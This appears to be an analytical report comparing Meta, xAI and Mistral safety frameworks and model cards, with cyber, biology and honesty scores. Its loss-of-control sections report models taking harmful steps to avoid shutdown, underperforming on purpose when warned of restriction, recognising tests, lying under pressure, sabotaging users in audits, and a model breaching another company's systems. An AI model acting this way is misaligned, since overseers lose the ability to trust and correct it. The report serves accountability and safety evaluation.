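In April, Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as moderate even without safeguards. The model had done well enough on simple challenges to require harder tests. It solved 86.4% of Meta's own set of 198 capture-the-flag challenges within ten attempts, above the framework's 75% threshold. On Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, it solved 65.4% at the first attempt. Anthropic had reported a score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of those 40 challenges.

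Meta tested the model under generous conditions, giving it a computer with standard hacking tools, letting it install others, and allowing up to 24 hours and 100 guesses at the hidden text for each challenge. Allowing only one guess lowered the model's first-attempt score on Cybench by 5.6 percentage points. Reviewers checked every success for cheating and threw out a few in which the model had followed a published solution.

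Muse Spark's limits were clearer on CyberGym, a test that involves finding flaws in real open-source software. It succeeded on 43.5% of the tasks. Anthropic reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Meta got 72.2% when it ran that model with Meta's own supporting software. This suggests that a poor test set-up didn't cause Muse Spark's lower score. Muse Spark mostly read the code and guessed at an input that would crash the program, whereas Claude compiled the program, ran it and watched where its attempts failed.

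The strongest evidence for the moderate rating came from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. It ran 27 private challenges, each built around a single attack skill, and gave Muse Spark 20 attempts at each. The model solved 19 of the 27 challenges at least once. Irregular also set ten longer scenarios in which the model had to break into a network, move from machine to machine and reach a final target. Muse Spark completed none of these. It scouted the networks competently and sometimes got into the first machine, but couldn't move from there to other machines.

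Irregular ran the tests with its own supporting software. Meta repeated them with different software and found no significant difference, so weak elicitation is unlikely to explain the failures. The scenarios weren't impossible either, since OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had solved 5 of 11 in an earlier version of the set. The 19 successes still matter because, as Meta acknowledges, a skilled attacker could use the model for the steps it does well and carry out the rest by hand.

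Meta did not repeat the hands-on cyber tests for Contemplating in June. It assumed that Contemplating's abilities matched Muse Spark's, reasoning that users could reach Contemplating only through a chat window, without the tools an attack would need. It also judged that several agents working together would have no meaningful advantage over one with the same computing budget. The first argument is sound for that product, but the second is a prediction Meta could have tested, and much of the reason for building Contemplating was that several agents might do better than one.

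| | Muse Spark, April | Contemplating, June | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, first attempt (%) | 65.4 | Not rerun | 92.9 |
| Meta's own challenges, first attempt (%) | 72.0 | Not rerun | 89.9 |
| CyberGym, first attempt (%) | 43.5 | Not rerun | 59.0 |
| Irregular's long scenarios, first attempt (%) | 0.0 | Not rerun | 0.5 |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
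| Cyber risk after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta raised the rating with Muse Spark 1.1 because it could no longer rule out that the model was high risk without safeguards. It also offered the model to outside developers through an interface that lets them connect it to their own tools. Muse Spark 1.1 had nearly caught up with its rivals on short challenges but remained far behind on long attacks. On Irregular's scenarios, it succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

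Under the framework, even a score of 0.5% can support a high rating. If the scenarios and the number of attempts were the same as in April, that score would be one success in 200 runs. The framework gives a single complete attack on a realistic network, carried out without setting off an alarm, as an example of what makes a model high risk. High risk is also the default until the harder tests are complete. Meta was being cautious, and its rating doesn't show that Muse Spark 1.1 was as good at hacking as its rivals.

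As with biology, Meta relied on safeguards to reduce the risk. In one test, 2.8% of attempts to get help with cyberattacks by chat succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5 and 42.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 also refused 5.7% of harmless requests, more than either rival but about half as many as the original Muse Spark.

### Loss of control and a model that recognises tests

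Meta rated all three models as moderate or lower for loss of control. Part of this finding concerns whether a model could speed up AI research so much that safety testing fell behind. Meta tested Muse Spark on machine-learning competitions originally held for people. It won a medal in 15.8% of them, compared with the 60% that Meta treats as a warning sign. It succeeded on 42.9% of programming tasks that would take a person more than an hour, below a warning level of about 50%. It also beat the best published human result on five of 20 research problems.

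Meta also tested Muse Spark on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model acting on its own takes harmful steps when its interests seem to be at stake, for example to avoid being shut down. Muse Spark took such steps in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate for more capable models, so Muse Spark would have been about two percentage points under the limit. Meta announced the framework and its testing of Muse Spark together, on 8 April, so readers can't tell whether it chose the limit before it knew the result.

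By July the rate had fallen to 1.1%. On another test, Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 was honest under pressure in 95.7% of cases, up from 89.1%. Retraining may have made the model much better behaved, or the model may have become better at recognising the test. Apollo Research's work on the original Muse Spark makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined Muse Spark before its release. According to Meta, Muse Spark showed the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" Apollo had ever observed, often stating in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. This makes the results of behavioural tests less reliable, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it usually would. Apollo could not determine whether the model's awareness had changed its behaviour.

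Meta followed this up with its own tests. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 19.8% of cases on public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% on Meta's internal ones. Meta then looked for effects on behaviour in 20 evaluations and found them in three. It said none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release the model. On the chemical and biological tests, the model voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of cases.

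These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they include only suspicions that the model wrote down. When Meta asked Muse Spark directly whether a task was a safety test, it recognised about 43% of the tests overall and 66% of the loss-of-control tests. It could therefore recognise many more tests than it mentioned unprompted. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible and that behavioural tests can't rule this out.

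Meta also checked whether the model would hide dangerous knowledge. When told to do badly on chemistry and biology questions but answer others normally, the model scored about 32 percentage points lower on those questions and almost the same on the rest. A second model that read its reasoning caught more than 90% of these attempts. In another experiment, testers warned the model, in increasingly strong terms, that showing too much expertise could lead to its restriction or shutdown, but never told it to underperform. Its scores fell significantly on two of six sets of questions, and by about 4% on average. Meta called this "emerging evidence" of deliberate underperformance.

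Meta ran these experiments on chemical and biological questions. It had already rated the model high risk in that area, so hidden ability would have made the least difference there. Hidden hacking skills would have mattered more in April, because the moderate cyber rating was based on the model's failures. Nothing suggests that Muse Spark hid such skills. Its failures on Irregular's scenarios looked like a lack of skill, and it had tried hard enough to solve most of the shorter challenges. But the experiments don't settle whether it hid any ability in cybersecurity.

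### Closed weights and the models that followed

Meta's April announcement gives no reason for keeping Muse Spark's weights closed. Meta says only that its standards apply to both open and closed models, and its framework still describes openness as a benefit. The test results would have been reason enough, because Meta's case for release relied on refusals, filters and monitoring, which it could not enforce on someone with a copy of the weights.

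The framework has stricter rules for open-weight models. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it must train a test copy in the dangerous subject to see how capable others could make it, and test its safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model. Meta did neither for Muse Spark or Contemplating because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. Its findings on those models therefore can't support the release of Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model released in August 2026.

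Muse Glimmer needs its own report only if it meets the framework's definition of a frontier model, and a smaller model less capable than Muse Spark 1.1 might not. The rules for Muse Spark 1.3, released in September, are looser still, because Meta can update a model without a new report unless the update uses substantially more computing power, crosses a risk threshold or makes the model materially more capable in a risk area. The July report came too early to cover either model, so it can't show whether Meta kept its promise for them.

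An August disclosure revealed that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing. Meta had foreseen a similar event in April. Its framework describes a model that breaks through an organisation's boundaries, perhaps during an evaluation, to copy its own weights or acquire resources. But Meta listed this among "emerging" risks, which it considered too poorly understood to measure, and left it out of the thresholds for loss of control. A moderate rating therefore did not mean that Meta had shown it could contain the model during a test. Meta also promised to update a model's report promptly if a major incident materially changed its earlier risk assessment.

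## xAI's risk framework and Grok model cards

xAI started reporting later than Meta. It published its first model card in August 2025, six weeks after releasing the model, and has published at least five more since. These cards contain many more dangerous-capability scores than Meta's Llama 4 card did. But the numerical thresholds that xAI adopted in 2025 limit how often a model may answer restricted questions or lie. They set no limit on what the model is able to do.

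### The draft framework of February 2025

Like Meta, xAI had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) is dated 10 February, and another draft followed ten days later. In the later draft, xAI (2025) divided the risks into loss of control and malicious use, which includes weapons and cyberattacks. It focused on misuse that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

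The draft listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, with a placeholder limit for each. For the virology test described earlier, the limit was "X% (e.g. 15%)", which is below the expert virologists' score. xAI would consider the safeguards adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits. It apparently meant to test Grok with the safeguards on, so a model with expert knowledge could pass by refusing enough questions. For loss of control, xAI suggested limits on how often a model lies and how much it values power, and a minimum for how readily it accepts changes to its values.

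xAI left the choice of actual tests and limits to a later version, which it planned to publish within three months. The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development". By xAI's own later account, it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024, so the draft did not cover that model.

The watchdog group The Midas Project found that xAI had missed its deadline of 10 May, three months after the first draft (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

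### The release of Grok 4 and the dispute over testing

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with neither a final framework nor a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that xAI had not disclosed safety tests for earlier Grok models either. The company didn't answer her questions about whether a card existed.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results warranted more safeguards. He also pointed to behaviour that xAI had not documented, such as Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, rejected the claim that the company had done no safety testing.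 He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4 but gave no results.

Both men could be right, since Marks was asking for published results and Hendrycks was describing unpublished tests. Marks also works for a competitor, and Nolan noted that OpenAI and Google had released models before publishing their model cards. But Hendrycks's reply gave outsiders no way to judge the quality of the tests or learn what xAI had done about the results.

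xAI supplied figures six weeks later. This supports Hendrycks's account, although xAI did not date the tests, so readers can't tell which of them it had run by 9 July. They also can't tell whether the filters that xAI described in August were in place when it released the model.

### What xAI reported about Grok 4

xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework, no longer marked as a draft, with the date 20 August. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date. It covers two versions of the model, one for software developers and one for users of the Grok website. The table compares their scores with human baselines, including two that xAI first published in a later card, and with the example limits from the February draft.

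| Test | Grok 4 for developers (%) | Grok 4 on the web (%) | Human experts (%) | Example limit in the draft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 60 | 71 | 22.1 | 15 |
| BioLP-bench | 47 | 44 | 38.4 | 20 |
| WMDP biology | 87 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| WMDP chemistry | 83 | 85 | 43 | None |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 79 | Not reported | None | 50 |
| Cybench | 43 | Not reported | None | 30 |

In BioLP-bench, the model has to find a mistake inserted into a laboratory procedure and describe it in its own words, which makes guessing harder than in a multiple-choice test. Grok 4 did better than the experts, though by much less than on the virology test.

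xAI named biology as its greatest concern and stated plainly that Grok 4 significantly exceeded the expert baselines. That was a candid finding to publish. The virology comparison is only approximate, since the experts' baseline comes from the version with images. xAI also did not explain why the web version scored 11 points higher than the developers' version. The web version may have had tools such as search, in which case the lower score understates what Grok 4 could do.

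xAI removed the model's safeguards for capability tests and let it run code for Cybench. These are sensible steps, but xAI gave no further detail on elicitation. It did not report how many biology questions it used, how many attempts the model had at each, or the margin of error. It also did not say whether "safeguards" included the training that teaches Grok to refuse. If that training was still in place, some low scores could reflect refusals.

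xAI did not publish the most important evidence for its cybersecurity assessment of Grok 4. It wrote that outside testers had found the model less able than a human professional to carry out a complete attack, but it did not name the testers, describe their tests or publish a score. It still relied on this finding when it decided that its ordinary refusal policy was enough for cyberattacks, although it added filters for biological and chemical weapons.

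xAI did not test for radiological or nuclear risks. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information, so models are less likely to learn it, and that they closely monitor nuclear materials. This is a reasonable argument for making these risks a low priority, but it doesn't measure what the model knows. The card also contains no test of whether Grok 4 could automate AI research and no uplift study. For loss of control, xAI measured propensities such as lying and flattery, and did not test whether the model could escape monitoring. It concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk overall.

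### Limits on answers rather than ability

On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) updated its framework and renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It did so to comply with California's new disclosure law, whose definition of catastrophic risk it adopted: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework has two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

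- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a set on biology and chemistry that xAI developed with SecureBio.
- It must lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

The restricted questions concern steps that someone making a weapon would have to complete. xAI identified these steps with help from SecureBio, RAND and others. They include planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous pathogens, learning how to make a pathogen more transmissible, and growing or altering it in the laboratory. xAI uses filters to detect conversations on these topics and block the answers.

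For MASK, testers put the model in a situation where lying would be useful and record its answer. They then ask the same thing in a neutral setting to find out what it "believes", and count a lie when the two answers conflict. The limit was already in the August framework. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, quoted it in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* and objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". xAI uses MASK because deception may make loss of control more likely. This reasoning has some merit, since people will struggle to supervise a model that lies to them. But a model can pass while lying almost half the time, and passing does not indicate whether it could evade its developer's monitoring.

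xAI dropped all of the February draft's limits on capability test scores. It may have had a good reason, since the virology questions are also useful to legitimate scientists, and forcing a model's score down to 15% would make it refuse many of these questions. A set of restricted questions is a more precise target. But xAI also dropped the rule that safeguards are adequate only if scores stay within the limits, and it kept a clause allowing it to release a model when the expected benefits outweigh the risk that a test reveals.

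The emergency provisions also became weaker. The draft committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent threat. Under the December text, xAI "may" notify them if it decides this is warranted.

### How Grok 4.1 outscored virologists and passed

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (17 November 2025) reports that, without safeguards, the model scored 61% on the text-only virology test, compared with 22% for the experts. xAI set no limit on this score, so it cannot make the model fail.

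The framework's 5% limit applies to how the finished product responds to restricted questions. The card's nearest measure is the performance of the filter that screens users' requests, which missed 3% of restricted biology prompts and almost none of the chemistry prompts. The model may have refused some of the prompts that the filter missed, so users would have received answers to at most 3% of the biology prompts. If these prompts resemble the framework's, Grok 4.1 was safely under the limit. With the same filter, it would have passed even if it had scored 90% on virology.

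The filter did worse against prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text designed to mislead an AI system. It missed 20% of the biology prompts and 12% of the chemistry prompts. The framework does not specify whether the 5% limit applies to such attacks. If it does, then to meet the limit for biology, Grok 4.1 would have had to refuse at least three-quarters of the prompts that the filter missed.

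Grok 4.1 narrowly met the limit on lying. It lied in 49% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. The comparable figure for Grok 4 was 43%, even though xAI wrote that it had trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest.

There is a good case for judging a model with its safeguards on. xAI offered Grok 4.1 through its own website and apps, so what users could learn from it depended on the filter as well as the model. Meta's 2026 framework also takes safeguards into account, but may require higher refusal rates from more capable models. xAI's limits do not change with capability, although each filter error could do more harm when the model is more capable.

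### Changes from Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.20

The tests in xAI's cards have changed repeatedly. The table shows each model's main capability scores as percentages. The Grok 4 scores are for the developers' version. xAI published Grok 4.5's WMDP cybersecurity score only in the next model's card.

| Test | Grok 4 | 4 Fast | 4.1 | 4.20 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 60 | 54.5 | 61 | 54 | 65.5 | 67.4 |
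| WMDP biology | 87 | 85.2 | 87 | 91 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 83 | 77.5 | 84 | 90 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| BioLP-bench | 47 | 39.0 | 37 | – | – | – |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 79 | 81.4 | 84 | 91 | 83.2 | 90.1 |
| Cybench | 43 | 30.0 | 39 | 53 | – | – |
| CyberGym | – | – | – | – | 80.4 | 79.7 |

Small differences between the columns mean little. For example, xAI changed Grok 4's reported virology score from 60% to 55% in the Grok 4.20 card without explaining why.

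Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper model that can answer with or without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (19 September 2025) concludes that the model is less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas. The scores support this, except that Grok 4 Fast scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

The honesty results are more troubling. Grok 4 Fast lied in 47% of cases with reasoning but 63% without it, which exceeds the 50% limit xAI had adopted a month earlier. When testers added an instruction to be truthful, the rate without reasoning fell only to 54%, still over the limit. xAI released the model in both forms and advised developers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add such an instruction. The model card doesn't mention the limit, so an outsider can't tell whether xAI granted an exception, took the limit to apply only to the model with reasoning,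 or overlooked it.

The Grok 4.1 card is the most informative of the early ones. In it, xAI reported human baselines beside its scores for the first time and added three biology tests. Grok 4.1 matched experts at troubleshooting failed experiments, where both scored 79%. It did much worse than experts at interpreting figures from papers (34% against 77%) and somewhat worse at planning gene cloning (46% against 60%). These results make Grok's expertise look less complete than the virology score alone does. xAI also warned that the baselines probably underestimate experts who know a question's subject well.

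In the same card, xAI corrected a mistake in its earlier ones. It had reported that Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast answered almost no harmful requests in a test meant to cover six languages, but it had scored only the English prompts. Across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. xAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, though the error shows why outsiders need enough detail to check a result.

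xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), of 7 April 2026, goes further on loss of control. xAI built an automated audit that places the model in detailed scenarios and looks for bad behaviour. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the sabotage scenarios and against xAI in 4%, less often than the two earlier models in the comparison. These scenarios confronted the model with evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as a plan to flood a village, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. In 9% of cases across the audits, the model wrote that it suspected a test. As with Meta's Muse Spark, suspicions that it did not write down could have affected its behaviour too.

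xAI also gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20. Some tested its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and others looked for deception and scheming. The card gives neither their names nor their findings.

In other respects, the card contains less information than its predecessor. xAI dropped BioLP-bench and the table of filter results. It wrote that the filter still refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge but gave no figure. Without one, readers could no longer check the 5% limit set in xAI's December framework, which was by then in force. The model had also become easier to hijack. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against a model that uses tools, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 5% or less for Grok 4.1.

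Grok 4.20 can run as several agents working together, but xAI tested its dangerous capabilities only with a single agent. xAI also wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on the cloning test, although its own table shows the model scoring 67% and humans 60%. The sentence closely matches one in the Grok 4.1 card that was true of that model.

xAI's conclusion about cyber risk was that Grok 4.20 did not exceed the best existing models on Cybench and so did not substantially increase the risk. This is the kind of comparison with rivals that McCaslin and colleagues warned about.

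### The framework of June 2026

xAI (2026) replaced its framework again with effect from 30 June 2026. The new version covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. xAI took these categories from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. It now promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year.

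The rule for releasing a model is firmer than before. xAI must complete its evaluations before a public release, and will go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. But the passages on weapons, loss of control and accepting risk no longer contain the 5% limit on restricted answers or the 50% limit on lying. xAI instead refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins, without giving their values. A developer can reasonably want to weigh all its evidence rather than rely on one score, but outsiders can't tell what result would make xAI hold a model back.

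xAI's view of cyber risk also changed within six months. In December, it wrote that its models remained below the offensive ability of a human professional. In June, it wrote that the most advanced AI models, when equipped with the right software, could already give attackers meaningful help with scouting targets, developing exploits and running campaigns. That statement concerns frontier models in general, but xAI applies the framework to Grok.

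### Two versions of the Grok 4.5 card

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), first published with the date 14 July, differs from the earlier cards in its aims. xAI had introduced the Grok 4 card by describing its commitment to reducing risk. It now wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to describe the model's strengths and limitations and show where it would be most useful. Safety is still a large part of the document, but it comes after long sections on coding, office work and search.

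xAI replaced Cybench with CyberGym, which Meta also used, and added harder tests of practical biology. One of them asks the model to find the most important error in a laboratory procedure without any answer choices, and Grok 4.5 found it 87% of the time. xAI also added radiological and nuclear questions, though only to test refusals. With all safeguards on, the model refused between 96.7% and 97.9% of dangerous requests in biology, chemistry and the radiological and nuclear category. These rates would have met the old 5% limit if the questions were comparable.

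The card no longer includes the human baselines, so readers have nothing to compare the virology score of 65.5% with. xAI also dropped the automated audit and the persuasion test, two weeks after naming loss of control and manipulation among its four main areas of risk. It may have continued these tests privately, since the June framework requires it to document its assessments but not to publish them.

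In honesty testing, Grok 4.5 lied in 0.67% of cases, compared with 27% for Grok 4.20. But xAI had changed the scoring so that answers in which the model was obviously playing a role no longer counted as lies, so the two figures can't show how much of the improvement is real. xAI also described the new result as an indicator to track rather than a pass-or-fail result, whereas the December framework had made the older test a condition for deployment.

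On 20 July, xAI replaced the card with a revised version. The revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) adds another coding test, FrontierSWE, and a section on engineering with tests of circuit design and three-dimensional modelling. These additions concern the model's usefulness, but two other changes affect the evidence on dangerous capabilities.

The more visible change is in the CyberGym comparison. In the first version, Grok 4.5 ranked first at 80.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 73.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0%, which a footnote explained was because Claude had refused the tasks. For the revision, xAI took its rivals' scores from their own system cards, using results without safeguards where possible. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%, and xAI added Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. Grok 4.5 fell to third place with the same score. The revised chart compares the models' abilities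 more fairly, because the original counted Claude's refusals as failures.

xAI also changed its description of the WMDP tests. It first wrote that it had run them with the model's normal safeguards on, then that it had run the biology and chemistry tests without any safeguards unless it stated otherwise. The scores did not change. The first description may simply have been wrong, or the safeguards may not have affected these multiple-choice questions. Without an explanation, readers can't be sure how xAI obtained the scores.

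The revised card has no list of changes, so only someone who kept the first version could find them. It also seems to contain a new error. The scores for Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 on a search test fell from about 85% each to exactly their scores on an unrelated machine-learning test. In the next card, Grok 4.5's search score was back at 85.3%.

### Grok 4.6

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) carries the date of the model's release, 12 August, so the six-week delay of the previous summer does not seem to have recurred. xAI revised it five days later and this time included a list of changes. The list names the tests with corrected results, including those for honesty and for refusing cyber requests, but does not give the old figures.

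The Grok 4.6 card includes more tests than the Grok 4.5 card. In cybersecurity, xAI added CVE-Bench, in which the model attacks copies of real web applications with known flaws. Grok 4.6 scored 39.8%, up from 35.2% for Grok 4.5. In biology, xAI added a second, internal test of virology troubleshooting, and the score rose from 44.1% to 47.8%. xAI also reported that the model refused 90.7% of the most sensitive biology questions that had no clear harmful intent.

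Grok 4.6 showed small gains over Grok 4.5 overall, with some declines. It did better on the main virology test but worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where its score fell from 87.0% to 79.6%. xAI reported that the model's cyber gains were mostly in defensive tasks. Outside testers examined a version without restrictions and, according to xAI, confirmed the company's results. xAI again withheld the testers' names and findings, although it thanked 14 organisations in the model card for other help with the evaluations.

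Stronger elicitation might also have raised the cyber and biology scores in the card, which all come from Grok 4.6's "high" reasoning setting. The model has an "extra high" setting that lets it reason for longer. xAI used it for several coding and engineering tests, and it raised the score on a circuit design test from 53% to 60%. It might have made little difference to the cyber and biology tests, but their published scores are best treated as a minimum.

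### AI research and the missing thresholds

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index criticised xAI for publishing no data on AI research and for not linking its thresholds to decisions. The first criticism was accurate for the cards described here that xAI had published by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, because none of them included a test of AI research. In December, xAI had written only that it might publish figures such as the share of its code that its models write.

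xAI filled part of this gap six weeks later. The first version of the Grok 4.5 card, and not just the revision, has a section on how well the model can help train and test its own successors. Its main test consists of 29 tasks that xAI's engineers face, such as debugging the systems used for training or finding out whether a model has learned to cheat its scoring. Grok 4.5 scored 57.1% and Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, according to xAI, ahead of the 52.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.6% for Claude Opus 5.

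xAI also reported a practical trial in which it asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that runs Grok's chat service. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes. xAI put three into use, which together made the service 1.5% faster at producing text and 3.1% faster at processing requests. The gains are small, but they are better evidence than a benchmark score because they come from real work on a live product.

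xAI presents these results as progress toward more capable models. It does not discuss them as a risk or state what score would call for new precautions. Meta, by contrast, compared Muse Spark's research scores with warning levels that it had set in advance. So xAI now publishes data on AI research, but readers have no published standard by which to interpret it.

The December framework required a model to meet limits on two scores before deployment, so the criticism about thresholds was too sweeping if it meant that xAI had not linked them to deployment. But the link was weak in practice, since Grok 4 Fast had exceeded the earlier version of one limit without any visible consequence. The June framework links xAI's release decision to its overall judgment of risk, but omits the numbers needed to check that judgment.

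This omission makes an important claim in the latest cards impossible to verify. xAI called Grok 4.5's knowledge of biology and chemistry "sub-threshold" without giving a threshold. It wrote that Grok 4.6's scores were below thresholds defined in its framework, but the December framework's thresholds concern refusals and honesty, and the June framework gives no values in its account of accepting risk. If xAI has a limit for the virology test, it must be above 67.4%, which is what Grok 4.6 scored. That is about three times the experts' average and far above the 15% that xAI had once offered as an example.

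## Mistral's documents and the European code of practice

Mistral appears to have published far less about severe risks than Meta or xAI. It reported high scores on hacking tests for Large 4, its October 2026 model, but presented them as a reason to use the model rather than a risk to assess. Mistral is the only developer in this comparison based in the European Union, which has a code of practice that calls for thorough testing and under which developers report the results mainly to a regulator.

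### From Large 2 to Medium 3.5

Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, two months after it signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft offers the model through its cloud service, and its catalogue has a space for the developer's safety information. In the catalogue entry, *Mistral Large (2407)*, the "Safety evaluations" section contains only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information." The entry describes a content filter, but the filter is Microsoft's own. The entry for the November version, *Mistral Large 24.11*, has the same gap. These gaps are weak evidence that Mistral published no safety evaluations, since it may have published information that it never sent to Microsoft.

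The evidence on Medium 3, released in May 2025, is better. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, checked Mistral's public documents against a long list of questions and found no risk evaluations, outside testers, risk thresholds or measurements of how well the safeguards worked. Mistral could have earned some credit without running any tests, because the report also gave credit to developers that said they used no thresholds or had hired nobody to evaluate risks.

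The closest thing to a risk assessment they found was a description of Mistral's moderation service, a separate model that helps customers "detect harmful text content along several policy dimensions". The service can filter Medium 3's output, but it doesn't measure what Medium 3 can do.

Mistral's most specific promise about testing concerns child sexual abuse material. In a passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, Mistral commits to "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" of its models' ability to produce such material. The same policy says Mistral will assess the models it hosts, for example through red teaming or phased release. This commitment doesn't extend to weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

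On 2 December 2025, Mistral (2025) released Large 3 with open weights and a permissive licence, and called it its most capable model to date. In the model card, Mistral lists three limitations, none of which concerns misuse: Large 3 is not a dedicated reasoning model, it can lag behind specialised models on images, and its size makes it hard to run.

Medium 3.5 is also an open-weight model. ConductAtlas's summary of its model card covers what the model can do, how to access it and what it costs, but mentions no safety tests. The summary could have left out a short safety passage, but is less likely to have left out a full set of weapons or cyber results.

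### Enkrypt AI's tests of Pixtral

The best-known outside criticism of Mistral's safety comes from Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security. Its *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) examined Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two Mistral models that accept images as well as text. Enkrypt AI rated the risk that they would produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons content as "very high", and gave the same rating for child sexual exploitation material.

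Euronews (2025) reported that the Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous weapons information than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For child exploitation material, Pixtral Large was 60 times more vulnerable than either model.

The weapons result suggests that the Pixtral models answered many requests that their rivals declined. It does not show that the answers were correct or would have helped anyone make a weapon. The ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since "40 times" could mean 40% against 1% or 4% against 0.1%. Enkrypt AI has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells protection against the weakness it reported.

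The child-safety result is harder for Mistral to dismiss, because producing the material is itself the harm and Mistral had promised to test for it. Mistral had partnered the year before with Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, but Thorn told Euronews that it was not working with Mistral on red teaming at the time.

### Large 4 and its hacking scores

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. It released the weights on 29 October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

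In the preview announcement, Mistral called Large 4 one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity and reported that it solved 93% of the 40 Cybench challenges. Large 4 also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real flaw in open-source software and then repairing it. Both results are also evidence about dangerous capability, because an attacker too needs to find a flaw and show that it works.

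Muse Spark 1.1 had a similar Cybench score when Meta decided it could no longer rule out a high cyber risk. However, the two companies may have allowed different numbers of attempts, and Meta also had results from long simulated attacks. Meta kept that model's weights private, whereas Mistral had already announced it would release Large 4's weights within the month.

The 82% score doesn't mean that Large 4 is the best model at hacking. It comes from one of three tests that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines into a cyber index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on that test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% because both declined tasks, as Mistral itself explained. On the other two tests, Astra beat the Large 4 preview by 63% to 51% and by 37% to 16%.

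When Mistral released the weights, it claimed that three more weeks of training had brought "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity. The score on the cyber index rose only from 50 for the preview to 51. Two Chinese open-weight models score higher on Mistral's own chart, at 56 and 57.

The same announcement contains Mistral's clearest safety figure. Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, compared with about 95% for the preview, 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Mistral described 96.6% as the highest rate it had measured among open models.

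It is a refusal test, so it provides little evidence about the risk from a model that anyone can download and retrain. Neither announcement appears to include a test of biology, chemistry or loss of control. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes the preview announcement on the model's "propensity to refuse malicious requests regarding cybersecurity", which again concerns the model's behaviour and covers only cybersecurity.

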